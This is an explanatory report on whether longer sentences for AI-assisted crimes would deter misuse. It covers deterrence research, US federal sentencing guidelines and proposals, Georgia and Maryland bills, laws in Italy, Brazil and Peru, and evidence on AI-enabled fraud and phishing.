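# Would Longer Sentences for Crimes Committed with AI Deter Misuse?

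## What is a sentencing enhancement, and how is it supposed to deter crime?

A sentencing enhancement raises the punishment for a crime when a court finds a specified additional fact, such as the use of a gun, a racial motive or the offender's criminal record. Several governments have proposed or passed enhancements for using artificial intelligence in a crime, for instance to clone the voice of a victim's relative and ask for money. Supporters often compare these laws with extra prison time for using a gun, and hope that longer sentences will deter people. That hope depends on a theory of deterrence that economists and criminologists have been testing for more than fifty years, mostly on robbers, burglars and thieves.

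### The legal forms

Legislators can attach extra punishment to a fact in at least five ways, which constrain the judge to very different degrees. If a statute allows up to ten years in prison for a fraud, the legislature can raise the maximum to fifteen when the offender used a listed tool. This changes nothing for a judge who would have given three years anyway. The legislature can instead require an add-on, such as two years on top of the sentence for the fraud itself. An add-on of this kind works as a mandatory minimum, a prison term below which the judge may not normally go.

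Sentencing guidelines are less binding. A sentencing commission can write the use of AI into them, which raises the recommended range by a set amount but leaves the judge free to sentence outside it. A general aggravating factor is less binding still. A judge may or must count it towards a harsher sentence, often with no set amount. The legislature can also create a separate offence, such as "fraud by means of AI", with its own penalty. This is strictly a new crime, not an enhancement, but the defendant may serve the same extra time, and a prosecutor can drop it in a plea bargain like any other charge.

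In the United States, the form of an enhancement also determines who must find the fact that triggers it. A jury must find the fact beyond a reasonable doubt if it raises the statutory maximum or a mandatory minimum, unless the fact is an earlier conviction. A judge alone may find a fact that affects only the sentencing guideline range, on a lower standard of proof.

### What two levels are worth

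The guideline form is the easiest to quantify. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* describes how a judge works out an offense level from 1 to 43, which measures the seriousness of the crime, and a criminal history category from I to VI. Together, the level and category determine which of the 258 boxes in a grid applies, and each box gives a sentencing range in months. Federal courts sentenced 61,678 defendants under this system in fiscal year 2024.

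The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Offense Conduct* (2025) explains that each crime has a base offense level, which "specific offense characteristics" then raise or lower. Some of these characteristics already concern technology. For example, under the Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), a person who illegally distributes certain drug-making chemicals through online mass-marketing still gets 2 extra levels.

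How much prison time that means depends heavily on the defendant's starting offense level. The ranges below come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) and apply to defendants in criminal history category I, which covers people with little or no criminal record.

| Offense level before and after | Range before (months) | Range after (months) | Added time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
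| 6 to 8 | 0–6 | 0–6 | none |
| 18 to 20 | 27–33 | 33–41 | 6 to 8 |
| 30 to 32 | 97–121 | 121–151 | 24 to 30 |

A first offender at level 18 therefore faces six to eight more months, while a petty first offender at level 6 faces no extra time. In the middle row, the two ranges meet at 33 months, so a judge could give exactly that sentence with or without the enhancement. As a rule of thumb, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Data Briefing* (2026) equates a two-level change with about 25 percent of the range. According to the Commission's *Sentencing Options* (2026), a new guideline approved in April 2026 and scheduled to take effect on November 1, 2026, incorporates the existing sentencing table.

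Enhancements can also go unused. When the Commission reviewed all 298 specific offense characteristics for its 2026 amendments, it found 26 that courts had not applied in five fiscal years and deleted them.

### The expected penalty

Why should six or eight months make any difference to somebody planning a crime? The standard answer is economic. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary choice under risk. A person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Let Y be the gain from the crime, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of conviction, and U the value that the person puts on an outcome. The crime is then worth

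EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

The offender has the gain Y in either case and receives the penalty f with probability p. For someone indifferent to risk, the expected net gain is Y minus p × f, where p × f is the expected penalty.

Suppose a crime carries a 30-month sentence and one offender in ten goes to prison for it. The expected penalty is three months. A seven-month enhancement adds 0.7 months, or about 21 days, to that expected penalty. Raising the chance of prison from 10 percent to a little over 12 percent would add the same amount.

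The best theoretical argument for enhancements rests on this equivalence. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the state does best by catching very few of them and punishing those few extremely harshly, because the expected penalty stays the same while spending on policing and trials falls. By this logic, a legislature that cannot afford more investigators can lengthen sentences instead.

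Becker doubted that real offenders fit the assumption. People with experience of the courts had long believed that the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this is true only if offenders, on balance, like risk. People who dislike risk would respond more to severity than to the chance of conviction.

Prison has a further complication, which is that offenders pay for the crime over years. Becker therefore counted the cost of a prison term as a discounted sum, in which later years weigh less. If a year in prison costs the offender c, and δ is the weight of next year relative to this one, a term of T years costs

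f = c × (1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^(T−1))

An enhancement adds time to the end of a sentence, the part that people discount most. For a patient person with a yearly discount factor (δ) of 0.95, the eleventh year of a sentence counts about 60 percent as much as a year served now. With δ = 0.7, it counts less than 3 percent as much. Lee and McCrary (2005) concluded in *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia* that longer sentences can make punishment seem substantially more severe to offenders only if they discount the future fairly little.

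### Fear and confinement

Crime may fall after a sentencing law for reasons other than fear of punishment. *Deterrence*, a 2017 book chapter by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, distinguishes general deterrence, where the threat of punishment discourages people from offending, from incapacitation, where offenders commit fewer crimes because they are behind bars. Nagin treats the effect of having been in prison as a separate matter. He and his co-authors concluded that incarceration, compared with penalties served outside prison, either doesn't change later offending or slightly increases it.

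Much of the older research could not separate the effect of fear from the effect of confinement. It compared crime rates with imprisonment rates, but crime can fall as imprisonment rises either because more people fear punishment or because more offenders are locked up. Crime rates also influence sentencing policy, so a correlation between the two does not show which caused the other.

Sentencing enhancements can help researchers separate deterrence from incapacitation. Suppose a burglar would have served three years under the old law and now serves five. He is in prison for the first three years under either law, so if burglaries fall in the year after the change, the extra confinement cannot be the reason. *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) describes an earlier study by Daniel Kessler and Steven Levitt that applied this reasoning to Californian enhancements,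 one of which added five years for some repeat offenders. Some crime rates fell by 4 percent soon afterwards, though a before-and-after comparison still has to rule out a decline that was already under way.

Any benefit from confinement comes later, in year four of the example, when the burglar is older. Nagin cites federal figures showing that released prisoners aged 40 or more had a three-year rearrest rate for violent crime 56 percent below that of prisoners aged 24 or younger. Confinement can still prevent a good deal of crime when it holds active offenders. Buonanno and Raphael studied a mass release of Italian prisoners in 2006 and estimated that each year of prison served had been preventing 14 to 18 crimes, mainly thefts and robberies. A legislature might reasonably want an enhancement for that reason alone, but it would then be paying for prison places, whereas Becker's argument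 relies on a threat that costs little.

### Certainty against severity

For over a decade, reviews of the evidence on deterrence have generally found that the severity of punishment matters less than other factors. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, reported consistent deterrent effects from changes in police presence, but "at most a modest deterrent effect" from lengthening sentences that were already long. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to decent legal jobs, and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Tyler (2024), reviewing research on how people perceive the risk of punishment, ranked the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

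Nagin's 2017 chapter narrows the finding about certainty to the certainty of being caught. The research he reviewed contains almost nothing on whether greater certainty of prison after arrest deters people, which is what a mandatory add-on provides. Much of the evidence also concerns visible police on streets. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. It is far from clear that more investigators would deter online fraudsters the way patrol cars deter muggers.

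The other qualification is that added prison time may deter more when the original sentence is short. Nagin thinks that going from no prison to a short term has a real deterrent effect, while going from ten years to fifteen has little or none. In one randomised trial he describes, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail got people to pay overdue court fines. The weak results for long sentences therefore don't establish whether adding a few months to a light sentence would deter crime.

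Two studies of individual offenders illustrate how widely results vary. In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, Lee and McCrary (2009) studied Florida, which moves offenders from juvenile to adult courts on their 18th birthday. They followed 64,073 young people who had been arrested at least once before age 17 and counted how many were arrested again for serious crimes each week. At 18, the share of arrests that ended in an adult prison or jail sentence jumped from about 3 to 17 percent, and the expected sentence became roughly 230 percent longer. If severity deters, arrests should drop abruptly in the week of the birthday, since little else changes on that exact day. The odds of offending fell by about 1.8 percent, a change too small to distinguish from zero, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 11 percent or more. They attribute this result to young offenders having short time horizons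 and barely distinguishing a nominally long term from a short one.

The Italian result is much more favourable to longer sentences. In July 2006 the Italian parliament passed a collective pardon that cut up to three years from sentences, and almost 22,000 prisoners left prison on August 1. Anyone who committed a new crime within five years, and received more than two years for it, would also serve the time that the pardon had suspended. Two people with identical original sentences could face different add-ons only because one had entered prison a few months before the other. Drago and colleagues compared 20,950 former prisoners over their first seven months outside, during which 11.5 percent reoffended. Each extra month of suspended time reduced the probability of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points, about 1.3 percent of the average rate.

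Economists express such results as an elasticity, the percentage change in crime for a 1 percent change in the expected sentence. Drago and colleagues estimated an elasticity in Italy of −0.74 over seven months and between −0.43 and −0.47 over a year. In Florida, the largest elasticity consistent with Lee and McCrary's data was −0.13. A two-level guideline increase lengthens a sentence by roughly a quarter, which would reduce offences by about 18 percent based on the seven-month Italian estimate and by at most about 3 percent based on the Florida data.

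Neither number can be applied directly to other settings. The Florida sample is young, and teenagers may be unusually short-sighted. In Italy, prisoners with longer suspended terms had also served less time, and Drago and colleagues get −0.74 by assuming that time served has no effect of its own. They also found no apparent deterrence among those with relatively long original sentences. Above all, the Italian threat was about as easy to understand as a criminal penalty can be. Each released prisoner could calculate how many extra months they faced, the threat applied to nearly any serious new crime, and prosecutors did not have to prove anything about how the offender had committed it.

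### Who knows the penalty?

Most criminal penalties are much harder to see. For *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005) telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties, asked about local punishment for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary, and compared the answers with each county's actual record. Of 20 estimates of the link between real and perceived punishment, 17 were statistically indistinguishable from zero, two were in the direction that deterrence theory requires, and one was in the opposite direction. If people in counties with heavier sentences do not believe the sentences are heavier, it is hard to see how the extra severity could deter them.

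One objection is that most of these respondents were never going to rob anyone, so they had no reason to find out the penalty. Pickett and Roche's *Arrested Development* (2016) criticizes prominent reviews for using methodological objections to dismiss this whole line of work, even though earlier research has failed to support the assumed link between actual and perceived risk. Offenders do sometimes know the rules that concern them. Lee and McCrary quote a twelve-year-old, arrested for stealing from cars, who knew that adult courts were harsher because police had told students so at his school. But the rule that offenders go to adult court at 18 is simpler than a two-level increase in offense level, and *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, notes that offenders know little about the penalties for specific crimes.

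### Conditions for an add-on to deter

An enhancement can therefore deter only people who have heard of it, or who at least believe that using the tool makes matters worse for them in court. Passing the law does not by itself give people that knowledge or belief. Unlike the Italian prisoners, who had a direct personal reason to know their terms, a first-time fraudster has no such reason to look up sentencing rules.

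The offender must also expect to be caught. The expected penalty is the length of the sentence multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so when that chance is close to zero, even a large add-on leaves the expected penalty close to zero.

The prosecution also has to prove the extra fact. Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as the product of the probabilities of arrest, prosecution given arrest, conviction given prosecution, and a sanction given conviction. An enhancement adds another probability to this product, q, which is the chance that a prosecutor charges and proves the extra fact, given a conviction for the crime itself. The enhancement therefore adds p × q × Δf to the expected penalty, where Δf is the extra prison time, discounted for how far in the future it would be served. In the earlier example, a q of one half reduces the 21 days to ten or eleven, before any discounting.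 Ordinary sentence increases avoid this reduction because they apply to everyone convicted of the crime.

Finally, the offender must have no easy way around the law. An enhancement raises the penalty for one method of committing a crime and leaves the penalties for other methods unchanged. Someone who can get nearly the same result with a different tool, or with the same tool in a way that leaves no evidence, can carry on much as before. Switching tools may still reduce the harm to victims if the penalised tool makes the crime more harmful, but not if both tools do the same damage.

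## Which laws and proposals punish a crime more when AI was used?

As of December 2026, the US federal sentencing guidelines contain no increase for using AI. The Justice Department asked for one in 2024. The U.S. Sentencing Commission considered a vaguer version but left it out of the changes it adopted in April 2026. A bill in Congress would raise fines for AI-assisted fraud but not prison terms. Georgia's legislature has come closer to a true AI enhancement, and Italy, Brazil and Peru passed laws in 2025. The measures differ most in whether they would cover any use of AI in a crime or only a use that made the crime more complex or more harmful.

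### The Justice Department's request

The federal proposal goes back to a speech at the University of Oxford on February 14, 2024, by Lisa Monaco, then the second-ranking official in the Justice Department. In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, she noted that American courts have long punished crimes more severely when the offender used a gun, because guns add danger, and argued that AI can add danger too. She said prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences, where existing law allowed, for offences that the misuse of AI had made "significantly more dangerous". If existing sentencing enhancements proved inadequate, the Department would ask for changes to them. Monaco expected this approach to deter people, but gave no evidence that it would.

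Earlier in the speech, she had warned against creating special laws for each new technology. She cited Judge Frank Easterbrook, who in 1996 compared a separate law of the internet to a "Law of the Horse", and she said that identity theft using AI is still identity theft. Her warning is compatible with an enhancement, which changes the punishment but not the definition of the crime. But if the crime is the same with or without AI, supporters of an enhancement have to explain why the sentence should differ.

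In a July 2024 letter, the U.S. Department of Justice asked the Sentencing Commission to add an AI enhancement to Chapter 3 of the guidelines, which contains adjustments that can apply to many kinds of crime. It would cover a defendant who used AI while committing an offence, preparing for it or trying to avoid arrest. The Department said the enhancement would differ from the existing increase for sophisticated fraud because it would apply to every type of offence and to unsophisticated uses of AI. It would also differ from the existing increase for using a special skill, because it would apply even if the tool required no skill.

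The enhancement in the letter was much broader than what Monaco had promised, because it left out her condition that AI make the crime significantly more dangerous. A burglar who asked a chatbot which day rubbish is collected on a street would arguably qualify, because he used AI to prepare. The Department did not say how many offense levels the enhancement should add. It wrote that an enhancement would "send a valuable early signal" to people exploiting the technology, which assumes that potential offenders pay attention to amendments to the sentencing guidelines. Surveys showing how little people know about actual penalties make that doubtful.

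### The rule that judges already have

Federal judges can already add time for some AI-assisted frauds. The guideline for theft and fraud adds two levels if the defendant moved the scheme to another jurisdiction to evade the authorities, if a substantial part of it took place outside the United States, or if it "otherwise involved sophisticated means" that the defendant intentionally used or caused. Three tax guidelines and the money-laundering guideline have similar increases.

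The guidelines currently define sophisticated means as "especially complex or especially intricate" ways of carrying out or concealing an offence. They give the example of a telemarketing scam with its main office in one jurisdiction and its callers in another, and also mention shell companies and offshore accounts. The definition neither mentions nor excludes AI. A scheme that combined cloned voices, fake company websites and automated money transfers could easily qualify, while a single phishing email drafted by a chatbot probably would not.

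The fraud rule also has a floor. If the offense level is still below 12 after the two-level increase, the judge raises it to 12, which means 10 to 16 months for a defendant with little or no criminal record. For a small fraud that puts a first offender at level 6, the two-level increase alone adds nothing, but the floor raises the sentence to at least 10 months. If Nagin is right that short prison terms deter best when the alternative is no prison at all, a two-level increase with a floor is more likely to deter small-time fraudsters than one without.

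Courts applied this rule to 977 people in fiscal year 2024, or 20 percent of those sentenced under the fraud guideline, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. About 720 of them (74 percent) fell under the "sophisticated means" part of the rule, which is roughly 15 percent of everyone sentenced under the guideline. The rule applied to the others because they had relocated a scheme (10 percent) or operated partly from abroad (16 percent), rather than because of sophistication as such.

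### "Advanced or emerging technologies"

In December 2025 the U.S. Sentencing Commission proposed a change that would have extended the rule to AI without naming it. Its *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025) gives two reasons. Some members of the public had complained that judges were applying the increase to commonplace technology, and the Justice Department wanted the Commission to consider merging the separate increases into one broader adjustment.

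The Commission offered two options. Option 1 would have replaced the existing increases for sophisticated conduct with a single two-level adjustment in Chapter 3 that could apply to nearly any federal crime. It might also have kept the same minimum offense level of 12. Option 2 would have kept the increases in the fraud, tax and money-laundering guidelines and updated their definitions.

Both options used the same new definition, under which an offence would involve sophisticated means if the offender committed or concealed it with "a greater level of complexity than typical" for an offence of that kind. The offender could do this by, for example, using "advanced or emerging technologies". The Commission put two alternative limits in brackets to invite comment on which to choose. One would count these technologies only when offenders used them "in ways not routinely employed by everyday users".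 The other would require use "in a more specialized, elaborate, or unusual way than an ordinary user would".

The bracketed wording would have made a great difference. Millions of people have chatbots draft their emails, so neither version would cover a fraudster who did the same. Running hundreds of simultaneous scam calls with cloned voices would probably count under both. But the rule compares offenders with ordinary users, so as more people learn to clone voices or direct teams of AI agents for legitimate reasons, fewer criminal uses would be unusual and the increase would apply less often, even if the crimes did just as much harm.

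Option 1 only partly met the Justice Department's 2024 request. It would have covered nearly all offences, as the Department wanted, but it required unusual complexity, a condition the Department had specifically wanted to avoid.

The Commission also asked how a new adjustment should interact with older increases for technology. It listed 13 guidelines with an increase for using a computer or an online service, mostly for sexual and drug offences. One of these, a ten-level increase for posting certain protected people's restricted personal information online, was among the 26 unused provisions that the Commission proposed to delete.

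The Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm that promotes free enterprise, objected to the technology clause but supported other parts of the definition. In its letter to the Commission, *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), the foundation approved of the proposal's emphasis on methods that increase the scale of a crime or make it especially hard to detect. It argued that such methods make a fraud different in kind for victims and for society, but saw no such justification for punishing the use of new technology. It warned that under the clause, a future fraudster might get a longer sentence for driving a newly fuel-efficient car. If the Commission meant AI, the foundation argued, it should name AI and explain "why AI makes the difference".

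The car example isn't very convincing, because both options required greater complexity than is typical for the crime, and driving an efficient car to a bank does not make a bank fraud more complex. The demand for an explanation is more convincing. If some frauds are punished more because of their scale and difficulty of detection, a judge can consider those directly, and it is not obvious what mentioning technology adds.

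### A change that did not pass

The Commission voted on its amendments for the year on April 16, 2026. *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the Commission did not adopt several of the more ambitious proposals, including the change to sophisticated means. It did pass what it called "good government" amendments, including an inflation update to the economic-crime guidelines and a simpler treatment of multiple convictions (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2026). The 2025 wording on "advanced or emerging technologies" therefore has no legal force, and the older "especially complex" test still applies.

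The Commission needs three votes to publish a proposed amendment and four to adopt it. Bishop noted that it had only five voting members at the time. Any two of them could have blocked the change, although it is unclear from the vote alone whether anyone opposed an AI enhancement as such.

At the same meeting, the Commission published a proposal to raise sentences for crimes involving drones, as Congress had directed in the SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025. Congress could give a similar instruction about AI, and the Commission would then have to respond.

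Without such an instruction, a change seems unlikely soon. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026), published in August, lists five items, and none mentions AI or sophisticated means. The largest is a general evaluation of the guidelines ahead of their 40th anniversary. The Commission could still add an AI enhancement under the items for new legislation and miscellaneous issues. But it sends its amendments to Congress by May 1 each year, and they normally take effect in November, so the earliest realistic date for an enhancement to take effect is November 2027.

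### The AI Fraud Deterrence Act

On November 25, 2025, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, introduced H.R. 6306, the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025). The bill would set separate maximum penalties for several crimes committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence". Its findings describe how scammers used AI to imitate the voices of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state.

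Its title suggests longer sentences, but a comparison with the existing statutes shows no increase in any maximum prison term.

| Crime | Current maximum | Maximum under the bill if AI assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Mail or wire fraud, basic form | 20 years; $250,000 | 20 years; $1 million |
| Bank fraud | 30 years; $1 million | 30 years; $2 million |
| Money laundering | 20 years; $500,000 or twice the sum laundered | 20 years; $1 million or three times the sum |
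| Money laundering in an undercover sting | 20 years; $250,000 | no change |
| Impersonating a federal official | 3 years; $250,000 | 3 years; $1 million |

The $250,000 figures come from the general federal limit on fines for individuals convicted of felonies. A court may instead impose a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from the crime, so someone who stole $600,000 by wire fraud can already face a fine of $1.2 million. For basic mail and wire fraud, the bill would therefore raise the maximum fine only when the gain and the loss were both below $500,000. Many defendants in such cases could not pay a $1 million fine.

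Read literally, the bill's mail and wire fraud clauses could give a wire fraud against a bank a lower maximum penalty with AI than without it. Existing law allows up to 30 years and a $1 million fine when the fraud affects a financial institution or exploits a declared disaster. The bill would double that fine to $2 million whether or not the offender used AI, then add a sentence that sets the maximum for AI-assisted violations at $1 million and 20 years. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend a lower maximum for using AI, and a court might well avoid that reading, but the text does not settle which maximum applies.

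The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (2025), an NBC News article on the congressman's website, gives a maximum of 30 years for AI-assisted wire fraud, but the figure in the bill is 20. The article also refers to AI "knowingly" used in a crime, but the bill has no separate requirement that the defendant knew AI was involved. This could matter for someone who bought a ready-made scam kit. Impersonating federal officials is already illegal, so the bill would not create a new crime. It would add the words "including with the use of artificial intelligence" to the existing law, along with a higher fine and protection for satire that carries a clear disclosure.

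Because the AI clause raises a maximum fine, prosecutors would probably have to prove AI use to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that the rule requiring juries to find any fact that raises a maximum sentence also applies to criminal fines. A prosecutor who wants a longer prison sentence would have little reason to take on this extra burden of proof. Two more levels under the fraud guideline would lengthen sentences more than anything in this bill.

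The House referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or "digital forgeries", a category that includes AI deepfakes. According to the Sentencing Commission's 2025 notice, the maximum sentence is two years when the image shows an adult and three when it shows a minor, for real and forged images alike. The Act therefore does not treat the use of AI as a reason for a longer sentence.

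### Georgia's repeated attempts

Georgia's Senate Bill 9 is much closer to a typical gun enhancement. The version the state Senate passed, the Georgia General Assembly's *Ensuring Accountability for Illegal AI Activities Act* (2025), would apply when a jury or other fact-finder finds beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant "knowingly and intentionally" used AI in committing a listed offence. Prosecutors would have to give notice by the arraignment, when the defendant first answers the charges, and the judge would have to state how much time the enhancement added.

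Georgia's list of offences includes stalking, exploiting elderly or disabled adults, and enticing children. It also covers whole parts of the criminal code, including those on theft, on forgery and fraud, and on offences against public administration, public order, and public health and morals. Murder and robbery are not on it. The state's legislators apparently had scams, deepfakes and harassment in mind, but they covered many other crimes.

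For a felony, the judge would have to impose at least two years in prison and a fine of at least $5,000. If the felony already had a minimum of two years or more, that minimum would rise by one year. For a misdemeanor, the sentence would be six to twelve months of confinement. Because these are minimums, they would most affect people who would otherwise have received the lightest sentences. A fraudster who was going to get five years might get no extra time, while someone who cheated a buyer out of $50 with a chatbot-written advertisement would face at least six months in jail.

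Under the bill, a person uses an AI system if they are the "proximate cause" of the system receiving an input or providing an output. A single question to a chatbot would meet that definition, though the prosecution would still have to connect that question to the crime. The bill defines AI just as broadly, as any machine-based system that takes in information and uses it to emulate a human cognitive process such as predicting or communicating. That could include a spam filter or the autocomplete on a phone.

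SB 9 came close to passing. The Senate approved it on March 4, 2025, and the House approved a different version on March 27, according to Open States' legislative record, *Ensuring Accountability for Illegal AI Activities Act* (2025). The two chambers evidently never agreed on a common text, since LegiList's *Ensuring Accountability for Illegal AI Activities Act* (2026) lists the bill as failed, with its last action in January 2026.

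Georgia legislators then put nearly the same enhancement into two other bills. A House committee's version of SB 594 combined it with new offences of election interference and digital identity fraud. Because of careless drafting, the enhancement would apply to "fraudulent election interference" under section 21-2-604 of the state code, although the bill would create that offence in section 21-2-605. A Senate committee's version of HB 171, the *Ensuring Accountability for Illegal AI Activities Act* (2026), combined the enhancement with a new offence concerning AI-generated material harmful to minors.

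Sources disagree about whether Georgia's SB 594 passed. The Judicial Council of Georgia's *Summary of Enacted Legislation* (2026) lists it as passed and effective July 1, 2026. BillTrack50's *Internet and E-mail Fraud; the criminal offense of digital identity fraud; establish* (2026) marks it as dead on April 2, the last day of the session, after the House passed an amended version on March 25. The Judicial Council would normally be the better authority, but its entry on the bill covers only the new offences and the rules for campaign advertisements, not longer sentences for using AI. HB 171 does not appear among the criminal bills in the summary. Anyone citing Georgia as a state with an AI enhancement in force would first need to check the final text of SB 594.

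### A separate offence in Maryland

Maryland expanded its law on identity fraud. LegiScan's *Criminal Law* (2026) records that the governor approved Senate Bill 8, on identity fraud with AI and deepfake representations, on May 12, 2026. The bill had a House counterpart, HB 184. Its sponsors had introduced an earlier version, SB 905, in the 2025 session, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* (2025).

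A separate offence makes the deepfake part of the crime. If prosecutors cannot prove it, they lose that charge, though they may still have others, whereas a failed enhancement leaves the original conviction in place. But a separate offence can cover conduct that older offences missed, such as imitating somebody's voice without using their name or bank details. Closing such a gap can increase the chance of any punishment, which an enhancement cannot do. Florida's attorney general has also proposed criminal penalties for AI developers whose chatbots facilitate crimes (WFTV, *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots*, 2026), but that proposal does not address how to sentence the user.

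### Laws abroad

Italy has one of the broadest AI-specific aggravating factors. Law 132 of 2025 added the use of AI to the penal code's list of general aggravating factors, so it can apply to almost any crime. It applies only if the AI was an insidious means of committing the crime, or if its use hindered public or private defence against the crime or made the consequences worse. The code allows a sentence increase of up to one third for this type of factor, and judges may weigh it against mitigating factors.

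These conditions are closer to Monaco's speech than the Justice Department's own letter was. An Italian prosecutor has to show what the AI contributed, so a thief who used a chatbot to translate a road sign on the way to a burglary should not receive a longer sentence. But judges have wide discretion over what counts as "insidious", and potential offenders can hardly predict how much extra time they face. The same law also made it a separate offence, punishable by one to five years in prison, to cause unjust harm by distributing deceptive AI-generated images, video or voices of a person without their consent.

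Brazil's Law 15.123 of 2025 is much narrower and covers only psychological violence against women, which ordinarily carries a sentence of six months to two years. The penalty rises by half if the offender used AI or any other technology that alters the victim's image or voice. Because the law includes other technologies, prosecutors have less need to prove which software produced a fake. Peru also amended its penal code in 2025 to treat the use of AI as an aggravating factor.

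All three laws are too recent for a convincing comparison of crime before and after. Researchers will also struggle to isolate the laws' effects because AI tools have been improving and spreading so quickly over the same period.

### One crime under different rules

The table compares the measures that would increase the punishment for an existing crime. The mental state in the third column concerns the use of AI or sophisticated means, not the crime itself.

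| Measure | Trigger | Required mental state | Added penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department request, 2024 | Any use of AI in preparing or committing a crime or avoiding arrest | None specified | Unspecified increase in offense level | Not adopted |
| Sentencing Commission proposal, 2025 | Unusual complexity, including through new technology | Intent (in brackets in Option 1) | 2 levels, possible floor of 12 | Not adopted in April 2026 |
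| H.R. 6306 | Assistance of AI in fraud, laundering or impersonation | None specified | Higher maximum fines | Referred to committee, November 2025 |
| Georgia SB 9 | Use of AI in a listed offence | Knowing and intentional use | Minimum of 2 years for most listed felonies, 6 months for misdemeanors | Failed; similar text in later bills |
| Italy, Law 132 | AI was insidious, hindered defence or worsened the harm | General rules of the penal code | Up to one third | Passed in 2025 |
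| Brazil, Law 15.123 | AI or other alteration of the victim's image or voice | None specified | One half | Passed in 2025 |

A first offender who clones a young man's voice, phones his grandmother and persuades her to send $4,000 would face a range of 0 to 6 months under the federal guidelines, before other adjustments such as one for a vulnerable victim. Wire fraud starts at level 7, and the loss is too small to raise it. If the Commission had granted the Justice Department's request and set the increase at two levels, the range would be 4 to 10 months. If a judge considered the call sophisticated, the minimum offense level for sophisticated fraud would raise the range to 10 to 16 months, though one cloned voice is unlikely to be "especially complex" under the current test. H.R. 6306 would raise the maximum fine from $250,000 to $1 million without changing the prison range. Under Georgia's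 SB 9, the same call, charged as felony theft, would carry a sentence of at least two years.

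## Does using AI make a crime worse, or do existing penalties already count the harm?

AI can make a crime worse by helping one person deceive more people, or deceive them more convincingly. But federal fraud sentences already rise steeply with the money lost and the number of victims, so an extra penalty for AI would often count the same harm twice. An extra penalty is easier to justify where existing rules miss something, such as a risk of death or a lower chance of arrest.

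### What AI adds to a crime

Supporters of extra punishment argue that AI lets one offender reach more victims, makes impersonation more convincing, hides the offender and replaces skills that criminals used to need. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

The main official US source on scale is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), whose *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints with AI-related information and $893 million in losses. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a cybersecurity news article, puts total reported losses that year at $20.9 billion, from more than a million complaints. AI therefore featured in about 2 percent of complaints and 4 percent of losses.

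The true figures could be much higher because, as the FBI points out, many victims never realize that AI was involved. But "AI-related" is a loose category that could include someone who lost money on shares in a fake AI company, even if the scammer wrote every message without AI.

Dividing the FBI's losses by its complaint counts gives a rough idea of whether AI-related frauds cost each victim more.

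| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $27,000 | $25,000 |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $34,000 | $45,000 |

In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment. AI-related cases of this fraud cost nearly twice the average, while AI-related romance and tech-support scams cost about a quarter less than the average for those scams. A few very large losses can shift these averages a lot, so the figures don't establish that AI makes any type of fraud more costly. They are still a reason not to assume that a fraud is worse whenever AI is involved.

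Averages per victim also don't show whether AI increases the number of victims. The FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient. Investment complaints rose by 52 percent between 2024 and 2025, from 47,919 to 72,984, but nobody can tell from the FBI's numbers how much of that rise is due to AI.

The evidence on persuasion is better, because researchers can test it directly. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment on 101 people with spear phishing, emails tailored to get a particular person to click on a link. The click rate was 12 percent in the control group, 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated AI emails, and 56 percent for AI emails with some human help. With roughly 25 people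 in each group, the gap between 54 and 56 percent is less than one person, but the gap between these three groups and the control group is far too large to dismiss that way.

AI models have improved greatly since then. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers generated emails from people's public social media posts and asked participants to judge them. Participants with moderate knowledge of phishing rated the AI emails slightly more realistic than a separate group rated a comparison set of phishing emails. AI emails that seemed more personal aroused less suspicion (a correlation of −0.49). The study measured impressions rather than clicks or losses, but its results are consistent with those of the earlier study.

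The 2024 experiment shows that AI can match an expert, not that it can beat one. A skilled con artist could already write an email that half the recipients would click on, but he could not research and write thousands of them in an afternoon. An unskilled one could not write such an email at all. So AI mostly adds volume and new offenders, at least in phishing.

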